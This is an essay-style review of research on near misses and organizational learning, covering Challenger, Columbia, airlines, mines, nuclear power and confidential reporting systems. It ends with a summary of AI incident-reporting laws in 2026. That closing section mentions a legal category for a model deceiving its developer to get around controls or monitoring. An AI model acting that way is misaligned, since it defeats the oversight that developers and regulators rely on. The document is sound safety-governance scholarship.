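Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated managers who had a near miss about the same as managers who succeeded, and rated both significantly differently from managers who failed. Since only chance separates a near miss from a failure, the participants were partly rating the managers' luck. An organization that judges its managers this way has little reason to examine the decisions that led to a near miss.

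Further experiments tested whether near misses also change what people do. Participants ran a simulated Mars rover, entering its operations each day, and could consult estimates of wheel damage. In one of Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, two groups received the same failure data, but only one also read a paragraph about near misses. People with near-miss information chose the riskier option more often.

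Surviving a danger can be a good reason to lower one's estimate of the risk, so Dillon and Tinsley considered whether participants were simply doing that. Their analysis suggested that people felt safer without necessarily thinking failure was less probable. If so, repeating the official probability at a briefing may do little to restore caution, because people may already accept it.

*Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events* (Kirshner, 2021) attributes such choices to base-rate neglect, in which people give too much weight to the details of one case and too little to how often similar cases end badly.

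The effect also appears outside space missions. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) found that people who knew about earlier near misses were less likely to buy flood insurance, even if they had a special interest in risk.

Not every study finds that near misses change individual judgement. *Near-losses in insurance markets* (Heinrich, Seifert and Then, 2019) found that narrowly avoided losses did not affect how individuals valued the risk on their own, but did affect the supply of and demand for insurance when people had to guess what others would do.

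### "It held" and "it almost failed"

A near miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they describe it to themselves. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, distinguished resilient near misses, which people see as disasters that did not happen, from vulnerable ones, which they see as disasters that almost happened. If trees stop a mudslide just short of a house, the owners may conclude that the house is safe, or that they would have lost it had the trees grown elsewhere. People who saw a near miss as resilient took fewer precautions against the next danger, and those who saw it as vulnerable took more. The pattern held for a hurricane, a cruise and oil drilling, and for people with different levels of expertise.

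Visible harm makes people more likely to treat a near miss as a warning. In a later hurricane experiment, Dillon and Tinsley (2015, *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*) found that a harmless near miss made people less likely to protect themselves than no information or a near miss with obvious bad consequences did. The harmless near miss made people more optimistic but did not change their general willingness to take risks.

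This is a problem for organizations that could cause a catastrophe, because a near miss can cause no damage, however serious the event that nearly happened. NORAD's six-second false alert in May 1980, for example, caused no damage.

Real evacuations suggest that a false alarm doesn't always make people complacent. Dillon recounts in *Close encounters* that some South Carolinians evacuated in 1996 for Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that this experience had only a minor effect on people's decisions about Hurricane Fran later that year. Dillon concludes that people also consider the new storm's features, and that the same facts about risk will affect them differently depending on their earlier near misses.

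### Challenger and the damage that became normal

An organization can make the same mistake over several years. Each of the space shuttle's two solid rocket boosters was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, with the second as a backup. Engineers did not expect hot gas to touch either ring.

On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded one of the primary O-rings that sealed the booster joints to a depth of 0.053 inches. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that nobody reported this at the top-level review before the next flight. Erosion appeared in another joint in February 1984. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing. NASA treated the difference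 as a safety margin and kept flying.

In April 1985 the damage exceeded the calculated maximum. A main ring in the joint near a booster's nozzle lost 0.171 inches to erosion and never sealed. The backup ring also eroded, but it held. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, later explained that the calculation had assumed the main ring would seal. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, replied that if the analysis was wrong for the nozzle joint, engineers should also have doubted it for the joints between segments.

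NASA responded by testing the nozzle seals for leaks at a higher pressure, as it already did for the other joints. But the air used in these tests could blow holes in the putty that protected the rings, letting hot gas through. The joints between segments had shown damage on only one of the first nine flights, but they showed damage on more than half of the missions after NASA raised the test pressure there. Mulloy and a Thiokol engineer told the commission that they had known the tests could contribute to the damage.

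Marshall also imposed a launch constraint, a formal restriction meant to stay in force until engineers solved the problem or showed that it would not recur. Mulloy waived it before every later flight. In a July 1985 memo, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned that the same failure in a joint between segments could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order".

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance from this history. Vaughan explains in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair* (2024) that the archives showed engineers repeatedly analysing the damage and officially classifying it as an acceptable risk. The press had instead reported that NASA's managers knew the launch was risky and broke safety rules to keep to their schedule. In 2026, researchers applied Vaughan's idea to AI.

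Vaughan considers the first decision, in 1981, the critical one. The next flight had no damage, so the engineers thought they had fixed the problem. They expected anomalies throughout such a new vehicle and revised their standards one launch at a time. Over time, they developed more sophisticated tests and more sophisticated reasons for accepting more damage.

Vaughan's account is troubling for high-reliability theory because the engineers were doing much of what the theory recommends. They analysed small failures and changed their practice. Their trials showed that the rings could survive a certain amount of damage in the conditions of those flights, but not what would happen in different conditions.

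### The launch decision

Challenger launched on 28 January 1986 with its booster joints at 31°F (about −1°C). The joints had been at 53°F (12°C) on the coldest earlier flight, in January 1985, when hot gas passed a main ring and, for the first time, heat reached a backup ring.

The effect of cold was not obvious from the earlier flights. In the commission's list, all four launches with joints below 65°F showed some sign of heat or gas reaching a seal, but so did ten of the 19 warmer launches from which NASA recovered the boosters. All four cold launches also came after the increase in test pressure.

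Laboratory tests in 1985 gave clearer evidence. At 100°F, a ring kept contact with the metal as the gap widened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes.

On the evening before the launch, 34 people at three sites discussed the cold by telephone. Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the temperature was at least 53°F. According to Vaughan, they had prepared their charts in a hurry, and some of their data contradicted this limit. Marshall's managers challenged the analysis. Thiokol then conferred privately, and four of its managers reversed the recommendation without the engineers. Many people at the other sites had supported the engineers and were preparing to cancel the launch, but they did not know that the engineers still objected.

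Vice quotes Boisjoly's testimony that "it was up to us to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe, whereas normally, he said, the engineers had to show that it was safe. Years of flights returning safely with damaged rings had made this reversal easier, because managers could point to those flights, while the engineers had no flight data for such a cold morning.

The seals failed and all seven crew members died. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that those who made the final decision to launch did not know the recent history of the O-rings or that Thiokol's engineers still opposed the launch. It concluded that they were highly unlikely to have launched if they had known all the facts. This is a reason to improve reporting, but Mulloy and colleagues knew the history well and still judged the risk acceptable, so passing every fact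 upwards would have helped only if someone at the top had interpreted the near misses differently.

### Columbia

NASA made many safety changes after Challenger. Insulating foam, rather than the booster joints, caused its next fatal shuttle accident. During Columbia's launch in January 2003, a large piece of foam came off the fuel tank and struck the wing. The shuttle broke up in the heat of re-entry on 1 February.

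Foam had struck the shuttle on at least seven launches before Columbia's last, according to *What Your Company Can Learn from NASA's Tragedies* (Design World, 2014). Vaughan reports that the damage had been slight, so NASA replaced the affected tiles and treated the strikes as a maintenance problem. After Columbia's last launch, engineers asked several times for satellite photographs of the wing. The mission manager refused, partly because some requests had not gone through the required channels and partly because taking photographs could delay the next launch.

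The official investigation of the Columbia accident concluded that NASA had not fixed the organizational causes of the Challenger accident. NASA had strong reasons to learn, since it had lost a crew and a presidential commission had described its mistakes in detail. It still came to accept damage because earlier flights had survived it, this time from foam insulation instead of to O-rings. This is evidence that habits learned from one failure do not reliably carry over to the next, at least at NASA.

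However, both shuttle cases are famous because they ended in disaster. Near misses that NASA recognized and dealt with would have attracted much less attention. Larger sets of records can help correct for this selection bias.

### Which near misses airlines learn from

*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) studied American airlines from 1990 to 2007. It compared each airline with its own record at other times, so that lasting differences between airlines would not distort the result. Airlines improved after accidents, whether their own or other companies'. They also improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those without clear signs of serious danger.

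Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* reports that airlines learned from near misses only when people recognized the type of event and knew that events of that type had caused accidents before.

The crash of Southwest Flight 1455 shows what can happen when near misses reassure people instead of warning them. In March 2000 the Boeing 737 ran off the end of a short runway at Burbank, California, went through a metal fence, crossed a street and stopped near a petrol station. The pilots had made a steep, fast approach, a risky technique that had worked there before.

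These conditions limit how far near misses can replace catastrophes as a source of lessons. The near misses that led to improvement resembled past accidents, so airlines had already learned from those accidents which near misses to take seriously. An organization trying to prevent the first catastrophe of its kind has no such accident to compare its near misses with.

Airlines may still have been right to ignore the other incidents. Some types of incident may rarely lead to accidents, and studying them would then do little for safety.

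It is hard to tell whether near misses warn or reassure, as a month of surveillance at four airports shows. Aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision 21 times at Atlanta and five times at Memphis. But Atlanta had far more encounters between aircraft, so its rate was lower, at about eight per 100,000 encounters compared with about 30 at Memphis. Even a higher rate could mean either that an airport is more dangerous or that its staff are skilled at handling aircraft close together.

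### Whether leaders can correct the bias

High-reliability theorists reply that organizations can teach people to recognize near misses, and evidence suggests they are at least partly right. Robin Dillon, Peter Madsen and colleagues examined reports of anomalies on NASA's unmanned missions between 1989 and 2010. They found, in *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events*, that people reported more near misses when the organization emphasized safety and when a project's stakes were higher. Each factor made a difference by itself, and the two reinforced each other. In follow-up experiments, both made participants more likely to distinguish a near miss from a success.

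*Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects* (Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers, 2014) reports three studies with business students and NASA managers and contractors. Brief, subtle reminders of accountability, the importance of the project and the need to avoid risk made participants examine near misses more critically. The reminders worked even on the NASA participants, who had experience with hazardous projects.

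These studies measure whether people recognize or report a near miss, which is only the first step in learning. At Thiokol in 1985, Boisjoly recognized the danger and described it in writing, but no one halted flights to fix the joint. A message from leaders that improves recognition may have no effect on that decision if the same leaders also reward people for keeping to the schedule. Madsen makes the similar point that employees are very good at working out what their managers really value.

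Encouraging people to see every near miss as an almost-disaster can also make them more cautious without making their judgments more accurate. An organization that stopped work after each minor anomaly would soon learn to ignore its alarms. Leaders need some way to decide which near misses matter, and the airline study suggests that people often rely on past accidents to do this.

Vaughan's study of air traffic control offers a more hopeful example. In 2004 the Federal Aviation Administration moved radar controllers from Boston and Manchester, New Hampshire, into one large, bright room. Controllers used to working elbow to elbow now had difficulty hearing each other, and supervisors could not reach them quickly. Controllers, managers and union representatives redesigned the room, splitting the central ring of desks into two smaller circles with more exits.

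They made these changes without waiting for a collision. But the controllers experienced the problem on every shift, so it was easier to notice than a rare fault that leaves no damage. They also had a union and a legal right to take part in such decisions. Vaughan chose air traffic control as a contrast to NASA because of its good safety record, so the case shows that early correction is possible but not how common it is.

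### What would count as learning from a near miss

It is still unclear whether organizations act on a near miss when neither harm nor outside pressure forces them to. The FAA, for example, failed to act in time on pilots' reports about Boeing 757s.

Researchers could test this by collecting many near misses that harmed nobody and led to no regulatory attention, lawsuit or press coverage. Outside engineers would rate how bad each event could have been, without knowing how the organization responded. The researchers would then check whether the organization removed the cause, added protection or stopped the activity within a fixed period, and compare this with its response to accidents of similar potential severity.

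The high-reliability argument would be much stronger if organizations corrected the causes of their most dangerous near misses almost as often as they corrected the causes of accidents. If they usually waited for harm before acting, near misses would be a poor substitute for accidents as a source of learning, however carefully people reported them.

Such a test would have to count changes to the hazard, because an organization can look responsive by producing paperwork without changing anything important. Marshall correctly identified a serious problem in 1985 and imposed a launch constraint, but Mulloy waived it for seven launches in a row, ending with Challenger's final launch.

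## Whether accidents have made industries safer, and under what conditions

Whole industries are a fairer guide than NASA's two shuttle disasters to how often organizations learn from accidents. Researchers have followed several industries for years to see whether accidents became rarer after an organization or one of its competitors had one. Accidents usually did become rarer in aviation, coal mining, railways and space launches, but the improvement varied in size and source, and in mining it wore off within about five years.

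### Four industries

Flying was once very dangerous. Of the first 40 pilots in the US Air Mail Service, 31 died during its nine years of operation (Choularton 2001, *Complex learning*). By the late 1990s, American airlines had about one fatal accident in every three million flights (Haunschild and Sullivan 2002, *Learning from Complexity*).

Better aircraft explain part of that improvement, so the falling rate doesn't prove that airlines learned from their own accidents. Haunschild and Sullivan looked for such learning in 1,781 airline-years of records from American airlines, covering 1983 to 1997. They tested whether an airline's accidents and lesser incidents over three years predicted its rate in the next year, after allowing for its size, age and profits and for trends across the industry.

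The average rate was about 4.1 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures. Airlines that had more events recently had lower rates afterwards, but an increase of one standard deviation in the number of events was associated with only about 0.2 fewer per 100,000 departures. The variety of causes had a stronger association. An increase of one standard deviation in variety within each event was associated with 0.9 fewer, and the same increase in variety across events with 1.7 fewer.

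An airline executive gave the researchers an example of how different kinds of failures help an airline learn. One of the airline's pilots had an accident after taking off without de-icing the plane. Within a year, mechanics on another flight forgot to replace the engine covers, and both engines lost oil in the air. Either event alone would have looked like an individual mistake, but together they led the airline to notice that its pressure for on-time departures had hurried both the pilot and the mechanics.

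Variety mainly helped airlines that flew few types of aircraft. Those with mixed fleets improved through other airlines' experience and better technology. Airlines did not seem to learn more from severe events than from mild ones, since airlines with worse recent events had higher rates afterwards. However, poor management might explain both the severe events and the higher rates.

Madsen (2009), in *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, studied 20,864 American coal mines and their 938 fatal incidents from 1983 to 2006. According to BYU, Madsen's university, a mine that had a fatal accident was about 85 per cent less likely to have another over the next two years. This effect then faded, and after about five years the mine was as dangerous as before. A minor accident reduced the chance of a fatal one by 7 per cent, and only for a year.

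A fatal accident also lowered the risk at other American mines by 2.5 to 3 per cent. This probably prevented far more accidents than the larger reduction at the mine where the accident happened. A typical mine had a fatal accident only once in 250 years, so cutting its risk by 85 per cent for two years would prevent one accident for about every 150 mines that had already had one. The industry had about 39 fatal accidents a year, so cutting the risk everywhere by 2.5 to 3 per cent would prevent about one a year for as long as the reduction lasted.

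Madsen could not tell from the data why mines improved. Some of the change may have come from inspectors, and Madsen thought new regulation probably explained why the effect on other mines strengthened after three or four years. To explain the fading, Madsen pointed to staff turnover of 37 per cent a year. If every miner were equally likely to leave, only about a tenth of those who had lived through an accident would still work at the mine five years later.

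Baum and Dahlin (2007), in *Aspiration Performance and Railroads’ Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, followed the accident costs of the largest American freight railways from 1975 to 2001. When a railway's accident rate moved away from the level it aimed for, the company benefited less from its own experience and more from that of other railways.

Dahlin and Baum (2025) returned to the same period in *My Accident or Yours* and found that railways learned more from others' accidents than from their own, largely because outside agencies turned those accidents into recommendations and rules. Dahlin and Baum concluded that failures are "too important to leave for organizations to learn from on their own".

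Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to learn*, examined orbital launches worldwide from 1957 to 2004. They found that launch organizations learned more from failures than from successes and forgot the lessons of failure more slowly. NASA belongs to this industry, so organizations can improve on average while one of them repeats an old mistake.

### Learning, then forgetting

The fading that Madsen found in mines may be part of a cycle. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, argue that a serious error moves a company towards safety and away from other goals, such as efficiency and innovation. Those goals remain, and managers eventually return to them.

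Becker's Hospital Review's *After catastrophic failure, why don't some organizations learn?* describes a study of 146 pharmaceutical firms between 1997 and 2004. After a serious drug error, a company ran more extensive clinical trials and published more about them. Then press coverage faded, and the company's success in preventing another error made its managers feel safe enough to relax. The University of Texas at Austin's *Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) extends the finding to organizations as different as NASA and BP. That seems plausible, but the study measured only drug companies.

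Forgetting is most dangerous where serious accidents are rare. If an accident makes an organization safer for five years, the organization has that protection half the time when accidents come every ten years, but only a tenth of the time when they come every 50. Madsen found evidence of this forgetting in real mines, while Cooke only simulated it.

### What helped these industries learn

All these industries had many failures that left someone able to learn from them. By Haunschild and Sullivan's count, the nine largest American airlines averaged 3.1 accidents and 18 serious incidents a year between 1986 and 1996. Few of the accidents were fatal.

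Frequent failures are not enough to make an industry safer. Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet (2018), in *Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors*, report that over about 25 years the risk of a train accident fell by 70 per cent and the risk of dying in a car accident by half, while deaths from hospital errors showed little or no improvement. They suggest that feedback is noisier in medicine. Outcomes are an unreliable guide to what hospital staff should change because a patient may die after correct treatment or recover after a serious mistake, whereas a derailment clearly shows that something went wrong.

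It also helps if the organization survives to explain what happened. Dahlin and colleagues describe research by Kim and Miner which found that banks learned more from other banks' near failures than from actual failures. A failed bank disappears and people forget it, but one that recovers can show others how it did so.

Aviation also had strong incentives to learn. Choularton, drawing on Perrow, points out that passengers would avoid airlines they thought unsafe. In the United States, the FAA regulates the industry, the independent National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents, and the pilots' union presses for safety. A manufacturer therefore can't easily hide an unwelcome finding.

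Pilots had used this kind of pressure long before the jet age. In 1919, Air Mail Service pilots went on strike over safety. Afterwards, if a pilot and a field manager disagreed about whether the weather was too dangerous to fly in, the manager had to go up with the pilot for a circuit of the airfield. Deaths fell significantly over the next three years.

Even with all these advantages, aviation was sometimes slow to learn from accidents. On 25 May 1979, an engine tore away from an American Airlines DC-10 taking off from Chicago. Panels on the front of the wing that provide extra lift at low speed retracted, and the pilots lost the warnings that could have alerted them. The crash killed 273 people. A similar accident had happened to a DC-10 in Pakistan in 1977, and two more DC-10s had the same problem in 1981 and 1982.

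The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, had known about the danger before any of these accidents but had put the odds at one in a billion. It eventually fitted a device that cost a few thousand dollars and took a few hours to install. By Choularton's count, learning the lesson took five years, three accidents and a disaster. Learning at this pace is workable only for an industry that can survive every one of those accidents.

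### Downer's aviation paradox

John Downer, who studies technology and society at the University of Bristol, doubts that other industries can copy aviation's success. He begins *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer 2017) with a puzzle that he later developed into a book, *Rational Accidents*. Before an airliner carries passengers, the FAA requires evidence that each safety-critical system meets the billion-hour standard, which is far too demanding to test directly. Engineers therefore test the system's parts and calculate how safe the whole system is, given its backups.

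Downer argues that such calculations should not work, because engineers can never be sure that a test includes everything that will matter in service. To test whether an engine can survive sucking in birds, for example, they run it at full power and fire freshly killed birds into it from a cannon, since thawed ones have lost moisture. Experts still disagree about what kind of birds to use, how many, and how fast to fire them.

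Small doubts like these matter little for a machine that may fail once in 10,000 hours, but Downer explains in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* why they matter more as the reliability target rises. To go from 99.99 to 99.999 per cent reliability, engineers have to understand events that happen once in 100,000 hours, and each further nine makes the relevant events ten times rarer. Over a billion hours, some mistaken belief that every test has missed is likely to cause an accident. Downer calls this a rational accident, partly because the engineers had good reasons for their belief and partly because it is rational to expect such accidents.

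Yet airliners have now flown enough hours to test the predictions, and the records of most modern types confirm them. Downer argues that this is because regulators and manufacturers don't really depend on the calculations. They rely on knowing how earlier aircraft performed and keeping each new one very similar. Electronic flight controls and composite materials promised large fuel savings, but manufacturers waited to adopt them until military aircraft had used them for decades.

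Aircraft designs change slowly, so the lessons of a crash still apply to later models. In 1953 and 1954 two De Havilland Comets crashed after cracks formed at the corners of their rectangular windows, a weakness that pressure tests had not revealed. Airliners now have oval windows.

Many lessons are narrower than this. In *Anatomy of a disaster*, Downer (2010) uses the 1988 failure of an Aloha Airlines fuselage to question whether people could, even in principle, foresee every such accident. Investigators may learn how metal with a particular manufacturing flaw weakens around one arrangement of rivets in damp, salty air. That knowledge is valuable while manufacturers use the same joint, but nearly useless once they replace it.

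Concorde could draw on little of the experience gained from earlier airliners, because it flew at more than twice their speed and needed new wings, alloys and landing gear. It entered service in 1976 and had no fatal accidents for 24 years, until one crashed near Paris in July 2000. But only 14 entered service, and together they made about 50,000 flights. At the American airlines' rate of one fatal accident in three million flights, the chance of even one in 50,000 flights would be under 2 per cent. One crash is too little evidence to establish Concorde's accident rate, but it fits Downer's view that a radically new aircraft loses much of the safety that older ones gained through experience.

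If Downer is right, an industry can adopt aviation's methods, such as independent investigation, but they won't be enough to make it as reliable as aviation. It would also have to build up its own record of failures on its own stable design. An industry where one failure could be catastrophic might not be able to build up that record.

One weakness of the argument is that nobody has a measure of how similar two designs must be for it to apply. Other researchers found that many aviation engineers regarded composite airframes as a radical change. Downer replies that this only shows how conservative the engineers are. But if every successful innovation is judged modest in hindsight, the theory becomes hard to refute. To test it, someone would have to rate each design's novelty before anyone knew its safety record.

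Keeping a familiar design also does not guarantee safety. The 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft that had flown since the 1960s, yet two MAXs crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019. In January 2024 a section of another broke off in flight, apparently because workers had left out some bolts. Downer attributes the crashes to avoidable design shortcomings and takes the missing bolts as a sign that Boeing was losing the habits behind its earlier safety record.

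Not every hazardous technology needs to learn from accidents as aviation did. Dulac and colleagues pointed out that engineers can sometimes remove a hazard altogether, and then do not have to predict how often a safeguard will fail. Downer's argument applies to technologies that stay dangerous and depend on almost never failing.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

Nuclear regulators, like aviation regulators, demand extreme reliability in advance. But only about 400 reactors were operating before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, and they differed far more than airliners do. There were several basic types, most of which had gone through more than one generation, and builders adapted each plant to its site. A lesson from one reactor may therefore be of little use at another.

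After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts stressed that those reactors were unlike their own. Downer observes that if accidents at other reactors are irrelevant to a plant's safety, so are all the years in which other reactors ran without an accident.

The Three Mile Island accident showed American nuclear utilities why they needed to share their experience, and they set out to do so afterward. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators cut back the emergency cooling water because of misleading instrument readings. The reactor was at low power and escaped damage. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, and the operators there, who had received no clear warning about the earlier event, made the same mistake.

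In 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced staff to inspect member plants, circulates reports of faults and accredits training. Joseph Rees made the best-known case for INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the companies' belief that another serious accident at any plant could ruin them all. Each company therefore had a reason to help its competitors and pressure those that fell behind.

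INPO's defenders can point out that no American power reactor has had a meltdown since INPO began work. They can also cite the finding that accidents in the nuclear industry, most of them small, became less frequent after the late 1970s. The railway studies make it more believable that INPO helped, because railway companies also learned best when an outside body collected the experience and told them what to do.

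The American record since Three Mile Island suggests that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) made reactors safer, but this evidence is far from decisive. Even at the worldwide meltdown rate that Rose and Sweeting calculated, about 100 reactors running for more than 40 years would have roughly a one in three chance of avoiding a meltdown. The American regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so INPO can't be the only reason for the drop in small accidents.

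After Chernobyl, nuclear operators extended INPO's approach worldwide through the World Association of Nuclear Operators. They had a relevant warning in December 1999, when a storm flooded part of the Blayais plant in France and disabled some of its safety equipment. Fukushima's operators still relied on mistaken assumptions about tsunamis and on backup generators that one wave could disable together. Because the plant was in Japan, the accident does not show that INPO itself failed.

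Shared learning probably did make everyday operation safer, because plants have pump faults, valve faults and operator errors to report every week. A flood that overwhelms a whole site may happen once in a generation, and its lesson competes for attention with these more familiar problems. Progress on frequent faults is therefore weak evidence of progress on the rare ones that cause meltdowns.

Downer concludes that governments should prepare for meltdowns instead of relying on calculations that they will not happen. American evacuation plans were designed around small leaks, and at the time of Fukushima the regulator's fallout models reached only 50 miles. Operators also often build several reactors on one site, where an accident at one can endanger the others. Governments could change all of this without waiting to learn from another accident.

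### What an industry would need before its first catastrophe

An industry can learn enough before its first catastrophe only if it has smaller failures with the same causes. The mining results are discouraging because a minor accident reduced the risk of a fatal one by only 7 per cent. Researchers could test whether an industry is learning this way by recording which companies correct the causes of their small failures and whether those companies later have fewer serious precursors. If small failures declined but serious precursors did not, the industry would be learning to prevent small failures but not catastrophes.

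Learning from accidents also requires someone outside each company who can investigate a failure and get every other company to act on the result. The useful measure is how long a recommendation takes to reach the last company that needs it. For example, British Airways recommended a change to Concorde's water deflectors in 1995, but investigators of the 2000 Paris crash found that Air France had never made it.

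Designs have to stay similar long enough for old lessons to still apply. Developers could show this by publishing, before each new version enters service, how often and in what ways they expect it to fail. Forecasts that held over several versions would be good evidence that experience carries over. Frequent failures of kinds that nobody had forecast would suggest that each version was, in effect, a new technology.

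Lessons must then last through years without accidents. Inspectors could test this with unannounced checks on whether staff still use safeguards that companies introduced five or ten years earlier in response to failures, and whether they know what the safeguards are for. If safeguards lapse within five years, as they seem to have done in the mines, an industry would need repeated accidents to keep them in use.

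Civil aviation also benefited because military aircraft tried new technology first and crashed far more often. Airlines inherited designs after the military had found many of their faults. A new industry would need a similar place to make its early mistakes, where even the worst failure stayed contained. It could check whether it had such a place by comparing the failures that appeared there with those that appeared later in general use.

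## Whether failures are reported and investigated

A company that reports one of its failures bears most of the harm from doing so, while much of the benefit goes to competitors and the public. The report may lead to lawsuits, fines or bad publicity, and rivals may learn from it what the company is working on. Employees face a similar choice when deciding whether to report their own mistakes or a colleague's.

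Near misses are the easiest failures to hide because they leave no victims to complain. Suppose reporting one would cost a company $5 million in legal fees, delays and lost customers, and the fine for not reporting it is $1 million. If the regulator discovers one hidden near miss in ten, the expected fine is $100,000. The fine therefore gives the company little reason to report, though its managers might do so anyway because they think it right or fear the scandal if someone else reveals the event.

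Liability also discourages investigation. A frank written analysis can become evidence in court, so a company's lawyers may prefer that nobody writes one. Concern for reputation similarly discourages voluntary reporting. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. Some secrecy is justified, since a description of an unrepaired weakness would help attackers, but Sagan found that secrecy also kept nuclear commands from learning about each other's accidents.

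### Confidential reports in aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The FAA started a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend them, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began receiving the reports instead. The programme became the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

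The reporting form includes a strip for the name and contact details of the person reporting. Once NASA's analysts have no more questions, they stamp the strip with the date, return it, and keep no record of the name. They also remove other identifying details before adding many of the reports to a public database.

The returned strip proves that the pilot filed a report. To qualify for the system's limited immunity, the pilot must have reported within ten days and had no violation in the previous five years. FAA rules also bar the agency from using the reports themselves to punish anyone. But NASA passes reports of crimes or accidents to the authorities with the names attached.

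These protections limit what the data can show. The reports are a poor guide to how often something happens. Each is one person's account, which NASA does not verify, and several may describe the same event. Once NASA has returned the identification strip, nobody can ask the reporter further questions. The system also misses any danger that nobody noticed.

### Independent accident investigation

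Airlines must notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately of accidents and certain serious incidents, whether or not they want an investigation. The board can demand documents and testimony, take custody of wreckage and flight recorders, and publish findings that name the companies.

The National Transportation Safety Board has been fully independent of the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, since 1975, so it can criticize the FAA as freely as an airline. It lets the airline, the manufacturer and the unions contribute expertise, but keeps out their lawyers and insurers and reaches its own conclusion about the cause. Its final reports cannot be used as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to fight over the wording. It cannot order changes, but the FAA must answer its recommendations within 90 days.

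Aviation needs both systems. NASA receives many unverified reports of events that harmed no one, while the board examines a few events in depth. The board's investigation of the TWA crash brought United's near miss to wider attention.

### Reporting rules for AI in late 2026

No comparable system exists for AI. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted way of collecting near misses. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026) found that fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries it assessed (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

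California, New York and the European Union require developers of the most powerful models to report some incidents. The two state laws define those incidents in the same words (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025; New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties on general-purpose models since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
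| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| What counts | Three kinds of serious harm, and one kind of deception by a model | The same | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights |
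| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| Who sees reports | The state's Office of Emergency Services, which may share them within government | An office in the Department of Financial Services, which may share them within government | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
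| Near misses | Only the deception category | Only the deception category | Generally not |
| Internal use | Covered if the incident qualifies; large developers also send risk summaries, normally every three months | The same | Covered with narrow exceptions, but the details are undeveloped |

The three harm categories in the state laws are death or injury from theft of or tampering with a model, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and a catastrophe that a model helps to cause. A catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Officials would probably hear of these events anyway.

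The fourth category could cover a near miss. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), amendments to California's law limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. A developer counts as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so the maximum fine is less than 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue. In New York, the maximum rises to $3 million after a first violation. The law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the new office can add reporting requirements, including for information after an incident, so New York's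 rules may become broader than California's.

Illinois has adopted the same definition of an incident in SB 315, which KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* describes as the first American law to require outside safety auditors. These auditors might find incidents that a company has missed or hidden.

The EU AI Act's best-known deadlines for reporting serious incidents, in Article 73, apply to high-risk AI systems, such as some used in medicine or hiring. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how to fulfil it. Under the code, a developer has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Reports should also include an analysis of the root cause and data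 on related near misses, but a near miss by itself usually would not require a report.

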